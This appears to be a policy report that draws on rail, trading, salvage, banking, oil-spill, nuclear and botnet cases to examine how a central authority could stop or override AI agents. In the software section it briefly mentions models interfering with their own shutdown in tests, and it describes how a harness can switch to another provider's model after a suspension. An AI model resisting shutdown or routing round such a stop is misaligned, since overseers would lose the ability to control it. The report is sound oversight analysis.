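An electrical fault in a motor had almost certainly caused the smoke, and RAIB concluded that the passengers were at virtually no risk from fire. They put themselves in more danger by climbing out, because they could have fallen onto the track. The stop also left another train standing in the tunnel behind and halted the westbound service for 19 minutes, and some 800 people left the station by a long spiral staircase. Nobody reported an injury.

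The passengers could stop the train but needed the driver to open its doors, and he misunderstood the emergency. The controllers knew more than he did by then but had no way to reach him. RAIB found that fear spread because passengers saw little sign of a response and heard no announcement. People who depend on an AI system may also improvise when it stops without explanation, for instance by moving their work to another system that nobody has checked. Whoever stops the AI system should tell them what has happened and what to do next.

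RAIB made six recommendations to London Underground, including one to improve the design of the alarm equipment in the cab. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* records that London Underground reviewed the design and proposed no further action. However, a letter from the rail regulator (Eyles, 2015, *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station*) lists all six recommendations as implemented.

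In May 2023, about 100 passengers escaped from another train that had stopped partly inside a station, this time at Clapham Common. One possible factor, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), was that London Underground had not fully applied and retained the lessons of Holland Park. Trainers had used the earlier evacuation as an example for some years, but investigators quoted by Railway Gazette said it later disappeared from the syllabus.

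### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A trading firm's software can do great damage before its staff understand what is wrong. Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the firm's failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

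The fault lay in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so any order that reached the missed server with that flag would set off a stream of trades that continued after the order was complete.

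At 8:01, an internal system began sending staff automated e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

**At 9:30**, the market opened and the eighth server started sending orders continuously. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell which source these had come from.

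For the next 45 minutes, Knight's technologists looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. The SEC's order does not give the exact minute this happened.

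At about 10:15, Knight stopped sending the orders. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

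Undoing the latest change fixes a software fault only if the change caused the fault in the way the engineers suppose. Knight's engineers would not have needed to diagnose the fault to disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so a control that enforced the $2 million limit would have acted almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

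The router normally handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate business. Suppose that a needless disconnection would have cost $5 million (an invented figure) and that a prompt one would have avoided the whole $460 million loss. Disconnecting would then have been worthwhile if the probability of a serious fault was above about 1%. The staff did not know how large the loss would be, but a position far above its limit should have been enough evidence that the probability was higher than that.

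### Who outside Knight could have stopped it

The SEC's order does not examine which outsiders could have cut Knight off. The exchanges and other venues were best placed to do so, because the orders reached them through connections they controlled. But each venue saw only the orders sent to it, and only Knight's systems could show that the customers' orders were already complete. Blocking the whole firm would also have shut out customers who had nothing to do with the fault. The SEC can suspend trading in a stock, but here it would have had to suspend trading in 154 stocks for everyone. Neither blocking Knight nor suspending the stocks would have undone the trades already made.

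The SEC's market access rule puts a stop at a different level, the broker. Brokers must have automatic controls that block orders above set credit or capital limits before they reach the market. If a customer's program malfunctions, its broker should therefore catch the orders. At Knight, the broker's own router had failed, so the company responsible for blocking the orders was also the one sending them. A developer that runs its own AI agents is in a similar position, so an outside check matters more for it than for an ordinary customer.

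### Market-wide trading halts

American exchanges also have a central stop that requires no judgement at the time. They introduced market-wide trading halts, often called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. The present thresholds, in use since 2013, are based on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Effect on trading in US shares |
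|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

When a market fall triggers a trading halt, nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified or find out who caused it. The exchanges made the difficult judgements when they chose the thresholds, and the shorter halts end after 15 minutes without anyone certifying that the market is safe. A timed restart makes sense when the pause is meant to give traders time to take in news, but much less sense for a chemical plant, where the fault would still be there 15 minutes later. Trading was halted on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, when the market was falling because investors were frightened, not because anything had broken.

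A trading halt traps people who need to sell, and the prospect of one may make them sell sooner. China introduced trading halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. On 7 January, the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening. The thresholds were so close together that investors had a strong reason to sell after the pause, before the market closed. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

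Market-wide halts did not stop Knight Capital's faulty trading. The firm was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so it could move individual prices sharply while hardly moving the market as a whole. Rules that pause trading in a single stock come closer to catching such a fault. A limit on total activity in a data centre would have the same weakness as a market-wide halt, because one customer's agent could do serious damage without noticeably changing the total.

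## When authorities took over from operators: ships, banks, an oil well and a nuclear plant

Unlike a market-wide trading halt, which applies to every firm at once, intervening in a single troubled tanker, bank or reactor means taking decisions away from the people running it. Official inquiries have examined several such takeovers in detail. They reveal more about how a takeover can go wrong than about how often takeovers work, because governments seldom hold inquiries into emergencies that ended well.

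### Ships

On 18 March 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* struck a reef off Cornwall while carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship flew the Liberian flag and lay outside British waters, and salvors working for its owners soon began trying to refloat it. British ministers were unsure whether they had the right to interfere and let the salvors continue for more than a week. After the hull broke apart, they sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil, but by then much of the cargo was in the sea.

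The Intervention Convention of 1969 settled the legal question by allowing a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas after an accident that puts its coast in "grave and imminent danger" from oil pollution. The state must first consult the country where the ship is registered and notify the owners, although it may skip both steps in cases of extreme urgency. Its measures must be proportionate to the danger, and it owes compensation for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. Apart from the compensation, this is close to the procedure that Deeks later proposed for using force in another state's territory.

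By 1996, the British government therefore had ample power to direct a salvage. In February that year, the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground at the entrance to Milford Haven in Wales and lost about 72,000 tonnes of oil, most of it while salvors were trying to bring the ship under control. Maritime Journal's *UK marks 25 years of life and vessel-saving SOSREP* describes how communities, environmental groups and, soon, local and national politicians became involved alongside the owner, underwriters and salvors. The government could overrule all of them, but it had not settled clearly enough who should use that power.

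The government asked Lord Donaldson, a retired judge, to review who should command a salvage and when the state should intervene. His report appeared in March 1999 with 26 recommendations, and the government accepted them all, according to The Independent's *Lord Donaldson of Lymington*. The most important created the post of Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention (SOSREP). Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, dates the first appointment to 4 October 1999, more than three and a half years after the spill.

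The SOSREP is one experienced official who can make urgent decisions without asking ministers first. Ministers can replace the SOSREP, but they are expected to stay out of an operation in progress. HM Coastguard's *What is the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention?* justifies the arrangement on the grounds that maritime emergencies move fast and need prompt decisions by someone with the full authority of government.

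According to *UK Powers of Intervention*, a summary of the law, the powers extend to directing action "of any kind whatsoever", including destroying the vessel. They apply up to 12 nautical miles from the coast for safety risks, and up to 200 miles, or the line midway to a neighbouring country, for pollution risks. As in the Intervention Convention, people who suffer loss from an unreasonable measure can claim compensation.

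In most incidents the SOSREP does not need these powers. *The SOSREP*, an account by the shipping insurer UK P&I Club, describes an official who monitors the response, may take control if that is in the national interest, and may intervene if the owner's plan is not in the national interest. The SOSREP can also offer a damaged ship a port of refuge. The owner and the salvors therefore normally keep making the decisions until their plan proves inadequate, and they know in advance who will take over if it does.

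In January 2007, the container ship *MSC Napoli* cracked in a storm in the English Channel, and its crew abandoned it. Tugs began towing the ship towards Portland, on the south coast of England, but its condition worsened. Two days after the crew had left, the SOSREP had the ship run aground in a sheltered bay in Devon rather than risk it sinking in deep water. Salvors then pumped off most of the fuel. Containers washed ashore at the village of Branscombe, where crowds carried off the contents, and local people asked why the ship had ended up on their coast. A committee might have struggled to make that choice in time, since every council along the shore had reason to want the ship grounded elsewhere.

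One well-known success doesn't prove that the post works better than the system it replaced. Much of the praise for the post comes from the Coastguard, whose parent agency employs the SOSREP. Bays, in *UK SOSREP proves successful*, sees a causal link between government intervention and the rising cost of salvage. The SOSREP also depends on tugs owned by others. Royal Museums Greenwich quotes Stephan Hennig, the current holder of the post, as saying that no country can have enough equipment to be everywhere. Commercial teams do the salvage, and he makes sure they do it properly.

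### Banks

The SOSREP relies on judgement, but American banking law tries to leave regulators less room for it. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. An official who closes a bank is blamed at once, while one who waits may see the bank recover, or may have moved to another job by the time it fails. In 1991, Congress therefore gave regulators a duty to act as well as the power.

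The system is called prompt corrective action. Its statutory purpose is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2006) reproduces the statute. The trigger is a bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts can lose $8 billion before it is unable to repay everyone.

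The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* sorts banks into five bands. Regulators use several measures of capital to place them, and the simplest is capital as a percentage of assets:

| Band | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law limits its growth |
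| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | The regulator must generally take the bank out of its owners' hands within 90 days |

In the lowest band, the regulator appoints a receiver to wind the bank up or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator to run it. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents why that course would work better and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. A U.S. Code provision for credit unions, which are member-owned banks, sets a similar 90-day limit.

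This is a graduated response with published thresholds and a deadline for the regulator, but it did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, SVB's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, but accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly the price it paid if it intends to hold them to maturity.

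An invented bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital shows the effect. Suppose $40 billion of the assets are ten-year bonds paying 2% a year, and similar new bonds then start paying 4%. The old bonds would sell for about 16% less, a loss of $6.5 billion. At market prices the bank would have $1.5 billion of capital left, or 1.6% of its remaining assets, which would put it in the lowest band. Its official accounts would still show 8%, comfortably in the highest band. The bonds will eventually repay in full, so the difference matters only if depositors leave and the bank has to sell the bonds at a loss.

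On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to go the day after. Together, these sums were about four-fifths of SVB's deposits at the end of 2022. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. SVB's last regular reports had shown it as well capitalised, so the 90-day deadline had never started. The reported capital also didn't measure how quickly depositors could leave, and most of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit.

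SVB had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed, triple the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). But an open warning did not require anyone to act by a particular date. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors identified weaknesses in several examinations but did not lower SVB's overall rating until August 2022, ABA Banking Journal reported.

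The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but admitted that its own supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". The law firm Davis Polk objected that this review was essentially a self-assessment, written under extreme time pressure, and considered the inspector general's later report more independent. However, the two reviews largely agree about the bank's supervision. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors consider future risks as well as financial indicators. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a summary on the website beSpacific.

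Supervisors had made the same mistake in earlier bank failures. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes the inspector general's finding that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late to reverse the bank's decline. American regulators had to act when a bank crossed a numerical threshold, but that threshold missed the danger, and the warnings that did identify it didn't oblige anyone to act. The law would have been more useful here if an accumulation of overdue warnings had also set a deadline for regulators to act.

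A limit on an AI agent can fail in the same way. If the joinery firm capped its agent's spending but counted only money that had left the bank, the cap would miss everything the agent ordered on credit, and the total would look fine until the suppliers' invoices arrived.

### The Macondo well

The BP oil spill posed the opposite problem. The American government took charge early but could do little by itself. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil poured from BP's Macondo well, about 1,500 metres below the surface, until 15 July.

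Federal law puts the government in charge of the response to a spill of this size and makes the company responsible pay for it. Within two weeks, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard was named to head the response as National Incident Commander. In his report, he described one of his main duties as promoting "unity of effort" across the government. Uncertain authority, as in the Torrey Canyon spill, and too many participants, as in the Sea Empress spill, were both much smaller problems here.

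BP, however, had the engineers who knew the well, and it controlled the ships and remotely operated submarines that could reach it. *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (Snow, 2010) recounts that the Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator of offshore drilling, had limited scientific knowledge of its own. *Oil Spill Commission releases two new draft staff working papers* (McCoy, 2010) quotes the staff of the presidential commission on the disaster, who found that industry was unprepared for a deepwater blowout and that the government was "similarly unprepared to provide meaningful supervision".

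In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the government would push BP out of the way if the company failed to do its job. When reporters asked Allen about this the next day, he said it raised the question, "replace them with what?"

The government also lacked a reliable figure for how much oil was escaping. Officials first put the flow at 1,000 barrels a day and soon raised that to 5,000. The final government estimate was about 62,000 barrels a day at the start, falling to about 53,000 by the time the well closed. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the commission's staff as saying that the wrong figures may have hindered attempts to stop the well. In late May, for instance, BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well to push the oil back down. A stronger flow made this less likely to work, and BP gave up after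 three days.

The government gradually acquired its own expertise. Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a physicist, brought in scientists from the national laboratories, and officials consulted engineers from other oil companies. By July, these advisers could dispute BP's technical judgements in detail.

On 15 July, BP closed the valves on a new cap and the flow stopped. The pressure inside the well then rose less than the engineers had hoped. Oil might have been leaking through the side of the well into the rock, in which case it could break through the seabed where nobody could cap it. Or the reservoir might have lost pressure after oil had flowed out for nearly three months. BP wanted to keep the cap closed, while several government advisers leaned towards reopening it. Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California, worked overnight on the pressure readings and showed that a depleted reservoir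 could explain them. The government allowed the cap to stay closed, at first for a day at a time, while crews on ships monitored the seabed for leaks. They found none serious enough to require reopening the well.

Without its own scientists, the government would have had to take BP's word or overrule the company on a hunch. But by then the well had been flowing for 86 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010), the commission's staff wanted oil companies to write detailed plans for stopping deepwater blowouts and the government to review them. They also wanted the government to have more petroleum engineers and a quick way to measure the flow. Under these draft proposals, the companies and the government would have done much of that summer's learning before the accident.

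The SOSREP also owns no salvage fleet but can manage without one because several salvage firms compete for work. If one does badly, there is usually another to call. By contrast, few companies in the world could work at the depth of the Macondo well, and only the operator had drilled it.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The government lacked expertise at Macondo, but at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan a central order went against the judgment of people on site who understood the immediate danger better. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power to the plant's cooling systems. The fuel in Unit 1, one of six reactors, overheated and began to melt that night.

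The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) explains that the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had authority to plan and carry out emergency measures. Head office was supposed to send people and equipment, and the president confirmed the most important decisions over a permanent video link.

The national government first tried to make the plant's operators act faster. Pressure was building in the structure around the Unit 1 reactor, and workers needed to release gas before the structure burst. At about 6:50 a.m. on 12 March, the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, issued a legal order to do so. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the interim report by the official Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, explains why the order had little effect. With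 no electricity, workers had to open valves by hand in a dark building. One pair opened the first valve by flashlight, but high radiation forced the pair sent to the second to turn back. The pressure fell at about 2:30 p.m., after workers borrowed a compressor and improvised a connection for it. The committee found no evidence that anyone had delayed on purpose.

Fresh water for cooling ran out at about the same time, and Yoshida ordered his crews to use seawater. The inquiry's account and TEPCO's together give this sequence:

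| Time on 12 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:54 | Yoshida orders seawater injection into Unit 1 |
| 15:36 | An explosion wrecks the hoses |
| 17:55 | Kaieda orders TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater |
| About 18:00 | Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his advisers start to discuss the risks of seawater |
| 19:04 | The plant starts pumping seawater |
| 19:06 | TEPCO informs the nuclear regulator |
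| By 19:15 | The news reaches government emergency headquarters, which phones officials in the basement of Kan's office, but not Kan on the fifth floor |
| About 19:25 | TEPCO's representative at Kan's office asks Yoshida to stop |
| Soon after 19:30 | Kan approves the use of seawater |

Kan worried that seawater might help restart the nuclear chain reaction in the damaged fuel. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission told him this was not much of a concern, but Kan was not fully convinced. Ichiro Takekuro, the TEPCO executive in the room, thought repairs to the hoses would take another hour or two, so the meeting adjourned to get more information. When Takekuro phoned Yoshida, he learned that the pumps were already running and asked him to stop them because Kan was still considering the matter.

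Yoshida feared that if he stopped pumping, nobody could tell him when he might start again. He appealed to head office and to a TEPCO vice president near the plant, but both said the company could not continue without the prime minister's approval. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reported that he then told his workers to disregard the instruction he was about to give. He ordered them to stop, but the pumping continued.

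Yet Kan had only asked questions, and the one order with legal force was Kaieda's order to pump. Takekuro responded to the prime minister's doubts by requesting a stop, which head office then made an instruction. According to TEPCO's report, the company did so because going ahead without Kan could damage cooperation with the government and any pause would be short. The report attributes the confusion to head office putting an outsider's opinion above the superintendent's judgement. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because the request to stop came from TEPCO's own executive.

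The people at the centre knew very little about what was happening at the plant. The government's inspectors had already left it, and Takekuro depended on a mobile phone. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, from the final report of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, records that the group on the fifth floor learned of the explosion at Unit 1 from television. Advice from Kan's office usually matched what Yoshida was already doing, but when the two conflicted, TEPCO gave weight to the office's advice. The committee lists examples from three of the plant's reactors.

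It is hard to say how much Yoshida's disobedience achieved. Kan gave his approval so quickly that obeying might have caused only a short interruption. The committee thought the fuel in Unit 1 had already melted considerably in the early hours of that morning, and TEPCO later found that some of the water pumped in had escaped through other pipes before reaching the reactor. Given what Yoshida knew that evening, he was still right to continue, because an interruption would have made the reactor's condition worse.

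His method also misled head office, which believed that the pumping had stopped. TEPCO publicly reported an interruption of nearly an hour and corrected the story only in late May. During an emergency, a centre that wrongly believes its orders have been carried out may base further orders on that mistake.

The plant staff's own judgement was not reliably better. For hours after the tsunami, Yoshida and head office both believed that a backup cooling system at Unit 1 was working when it was not. At 17:12 on 11 March, Yoshida asked his staff to look into pumping water with fire engines, but the emergency plan did not assign that job to any of the plant's twelve teams, and nobody seriously took it up until about two the next morning. No TEPCO employee at the plant could operate a fire engine, so contractors did it, amid high radiation and outside the terms of their contract. At Unit 3, operators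 shut down a cooling pump before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours, according to the *Wrap-up and Recommendations* of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012 and barred the prime minister from overriding its technical judgements on plant safety in an emergency. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) questioned whether Japan had learned the broader lessons. It cited the government's response to COVID-19 in 2020, when the prime minister's office still lacked an effective command structure.

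### Comparing the four cases

| | Ships | Banks | Oil well | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that threatens safety or pollution, as one official judges it | Capital below a set level. At SVB, a run on deposits came first | A major spill | Doubts in the prime minister's office about seawater |
| Holder of the power | The SOSREP | The bank's regulators | The federal government, under a Coast Guard commander | The superintendent, by TEPCO's own rules. Head office overruled him in deference to the prime minister |
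| Means | Directions to the owner, salvors and ports | Closing the bank and handing it to the FDIC | Supervising BP's staff and equipment | A phone call and a video link |
| Speed | *MSC Napoli* aground in two days | Up to 90 days by law. SVB closed the day after the mass withdrawals | 86 days to stop the flow | 21 minutes from the start of pumping to the request to stop |
| Result | The ship did not sink in deep water, and salvors removed most of its fuel | An estimated loss of $16.1 billion to the insurance fund | The flow stopped after an enormous spill | The plant ignored a mistaken order |

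Speed alone is a poor measure of a takeover, because the fastest intervention in the table was also the mistaken one. Speed helps when the authority knows what is happening and has something useful to do, as the SOSREP did with *MSC Napoli*.

The FDIC has the capacity to use its powers. It takes over failed banks often, has staff trained to run them, and usually closes a bank on a Friday so that customers can reach their insured deposits by Monday. Once California had closed SVB, the FDIC knew what to do. Better triggers for intervention would have helped with SVB but changed little at Macondo, where everyone could see that the well was out of control. An authority that plans to take over from operators should find out whether it has the capacity to act, preferably by rehearsing, before it works on more sensitive alarms.

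Appointing one person to hold the power solves a narrow problem. It suited British salvage, where the participants had been pursuing conflicting aims. At Fukushima, the superintendent, the minister and the prime minister all had defined roles, and the trouble came from a liaison who had no power to give orders. The people receiving an order also need to know whose orders count and how to check that one is genuine. Kan had not ordered a stop, and head office would have learned this if it had phoned his staff to ask.

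As in a chemical plant, stopping is not always the cautious choice. Kan's advisers may have thought that pausing the pumping would gain time, but the reactor kept heating while they talked. The engineers at Macondo had a similar problem, because closing the cap might have burst the well and opening it would certainly have released more oil. Before ordering a stop, the centre should ask the people on site what will happen in the first hour afterwards.

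Yoshida could not openly refuse, so he pretended to obey. An emergency plan could let the person on site briefly delay a central order, provided he says so at once and gives his reason. The centre would then know the true state of the reactor and could overrule him if he was wrong. This right would be dangerous if the operator were hiding a failure or profiting from it, so it suits a superintendent who disagrees about cooling water better than a bank that wants more time.

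## How software differs from the institutions it is compared with

The authorities in all four takeovers dealt with people. When California closed SVB, most of its employees kept working under the FDIC, and when TEPCO's head office passed on a mistaken order, the plant's superintendent disobeyed it. An AI agent is software, so a central authority can do things to it that no regulator could do to a bank. The authority also can't count on the help or resistance that people provide.

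### What is easier with a hosted model

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from every customer it serves directly with one change to its systems, whereas the FDIC has to send staff to a failed bank and the SOSREP has to find tugs. Some developers also sell access through cloud companies, which would have to make the same change, but there are few of them to contact.

Pausing is easier too. In ordinary use, a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its output, don't change while it works. The harness keeps everything particular to the current job in text and files. An engineer can copy these, halt the agent and restart it tomorrow from the same point, which nobody can do with an overheating reactor. Suppose a clean pause and a prompt restart cut the cost of a needless stop at the joinery firm from $2,000 to $100. A runaway agent would still cost $40,000, so the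 probability of a runaway needed to justify a stop falls from 5% to 0.25%. The copy preserves only the agent's state, however, and a supplier's quotation may expire during the pause.

A developer can also go back to an earlier version of a model, whereas a government cannot return a bank's managers to an earlier state. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users excessively. It began restoring the old version three days after the release. But a rollback fixes only faults that the new version introduced. If someone has planted a false instruction in the agent's stored notes, the older model will receive the same notes.

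Overriding a model is only partly easier than overriding an institution. A model has no salary, career or voters to protect. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, but that is a different obstacle from a bank director who hires lawyers. The people around the model do have interests to protect. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a company shutting off a data centre risks liability and angry customers, because everything else running there stops as well. He added that if the company is not liable for leaving the data centre on, shutting it off may never be rational.

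Software can also keep better records. Investigators at Fukushima had to piece together phone calls partly from interviews, whereas a harness can record every instruction and action with its exact time. That helps whoever takes over see when the trouble began and what to reverse. But the developer's log omits the tools, so a full account requires the deployer's log too. Somebody also has to read the records, and an agent that acts every two seconds produces 14,400 entries in an eight-hour day.

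### What is harder with agents

An agent that takes 30 actions a minute will take 150 during a five-minute phone call between the deployer and the developer. A human buyer might not finish one order in that time. This speed makes override harder and strengthens the case for automatic limits.

An agent is also harder to shut down than a bank because it can be copied. California had one SVB to close, but an agent may be running in several places. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a basic harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere on the internet, often across several computers. The model itself is less portable. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and running it requires specialised chips, so it is hard to hide a copy on a laptop.

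Identical copies of a model share its faults, so they can all fail at the same time. Suppose that each of 1,000 human clerks has an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. About ten will make one each day, and their supervisors will be used to it. If the clerks are replaced by 1,000 copies of one model that all fail together on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten failures a day, but the supervisors will have had no practice when all 1,000 fail at once. A second copy brought in to check the first would make the same mistake. Copies with different instructions and tools will behave somewhat less alike. Shared faults also help a central authority in one way, because a single diagnosis and correction may work for all the copies.

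The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can take down the download page but can't reach copies that people already have. An op-ed in Gulf News on AI shutdown controls recommends that any promise to shut down a model state its limits, because a provider's control over its own service doesn't automatically extend to copies that others run. For these models, those at a higher level of escalation have to work through the compute hosts or deal with deployers one at a time.

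Even with hosted models, the harness can change suppliers. Nguyen says that a harness cut off from OpenAI could switch to Anthropic, then to other American companies and finally to a Chinese model. The switch need not involve any resistance. Suppose the joinery firm's contractor had added a second developer's model as a precaution against outages. When the first developer suspended the account, the harness would send the same job to the second model within seconds, and the second developer would know nothing about the trouble. The replacement might order the right number of hinges if the first model had malfunctioned, but if somebody had typed four thousand into the stock file, it would order four thousand too.

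Nguyen may be right that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, but the joinery firm doesn't need a guarantee. Its agent can't order anything without supplier logins, and revoking them stops the orders whichever model the harness uses. Gulf News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similarly broad advice in August 2026, saying that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

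Instructions already sent also cause difficulty. If an agent has sent a payment to another system, the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. A human institution has a similar problem with letters in the post, but the clerk who opens one may call to question it, whereas an automated recipient usually carries out any valid instruction.

Finally, many organisations may depend on the same model. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *CrowdStrike outage*, problems at third parties were the leading cause of the operational incidents that financial firms reported between 2022 and 2023. The more organisations depend on a model, the more disruption a needless stop causes, and the stronger the evidence should be before stopping it. A selective stop would limit the disruption, but the developer must be able to distinguish the relevant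 customers from the rest, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

### Coreflood, April 2011

The closest precedents for centrally stopping a program on other people's computers come from the policing of malicious software. One such program, Coreflood, stole financial information from the Windows computers it infected. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network that a criminal controls remotely, and each one regularly contacted a command server for instructions.

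On 12 April 2011, the US government seized five of Coreflood's command servers and, with a federal court's permission, replaced them with substitutes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), whenever an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the substitute server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The program started again each time the owner restarted the computer, so the server had to keep responding. The government therefore asked the court to extend the order, and the court did.

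Between 13 and 22 April, daily requests from American computers fell by nearly 90%. The court's order covered only the United States, so the servers sent no stop command to foreign computers, yet requests from abroad still fell by more than 75%. The stop command can therefore explain only part of the decline. Seizing the original servers had also prevented Coreflood from updating itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. The FBI was also warning owners.

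Stopping Coreflood was useful mainly because it gave victims time to make repairs. One hospital network found the program on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could focus on repairing them because it was no longer running and leaking data.

The government was more careful about deleting Coreflood than about stopping it. In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), a sworn statement, FBI agent Neumiller says the FBI had successfully tested a command that made the program uninstall itself. Officials did not use the command at first. A security researcher in Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons* warned that it might crash people's computers. The government then proposed to send the command only to identified victims who consented in writing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* gives a later total of 19,000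 removals.

All this worked partly because Coreflood was badly secured. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that Coreflood, unlike many newer botnets, did not check that commands really came from its controllers. The tactic does not seem to depend entirely on that weakness, since a later U.S. Department of Justice filing records that courts also authorised substitute servers against the GameOver Zeus and Dridex botnets, in cases from 2014 and 2015.

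An agent that uses a hosted model resembles Coreflood in one helpful way, because its harness has to contact the developer at every step. But a harness that runs an open-weight model on its own machine may have no contact with anyone who could tell it to stop.

### The Exchange servers, April 2021

In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of organisations' e-mail servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return. Microsoft released fixes, and the FBI joined a public campaign to warn owners. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds remained in the United States at the end of March.

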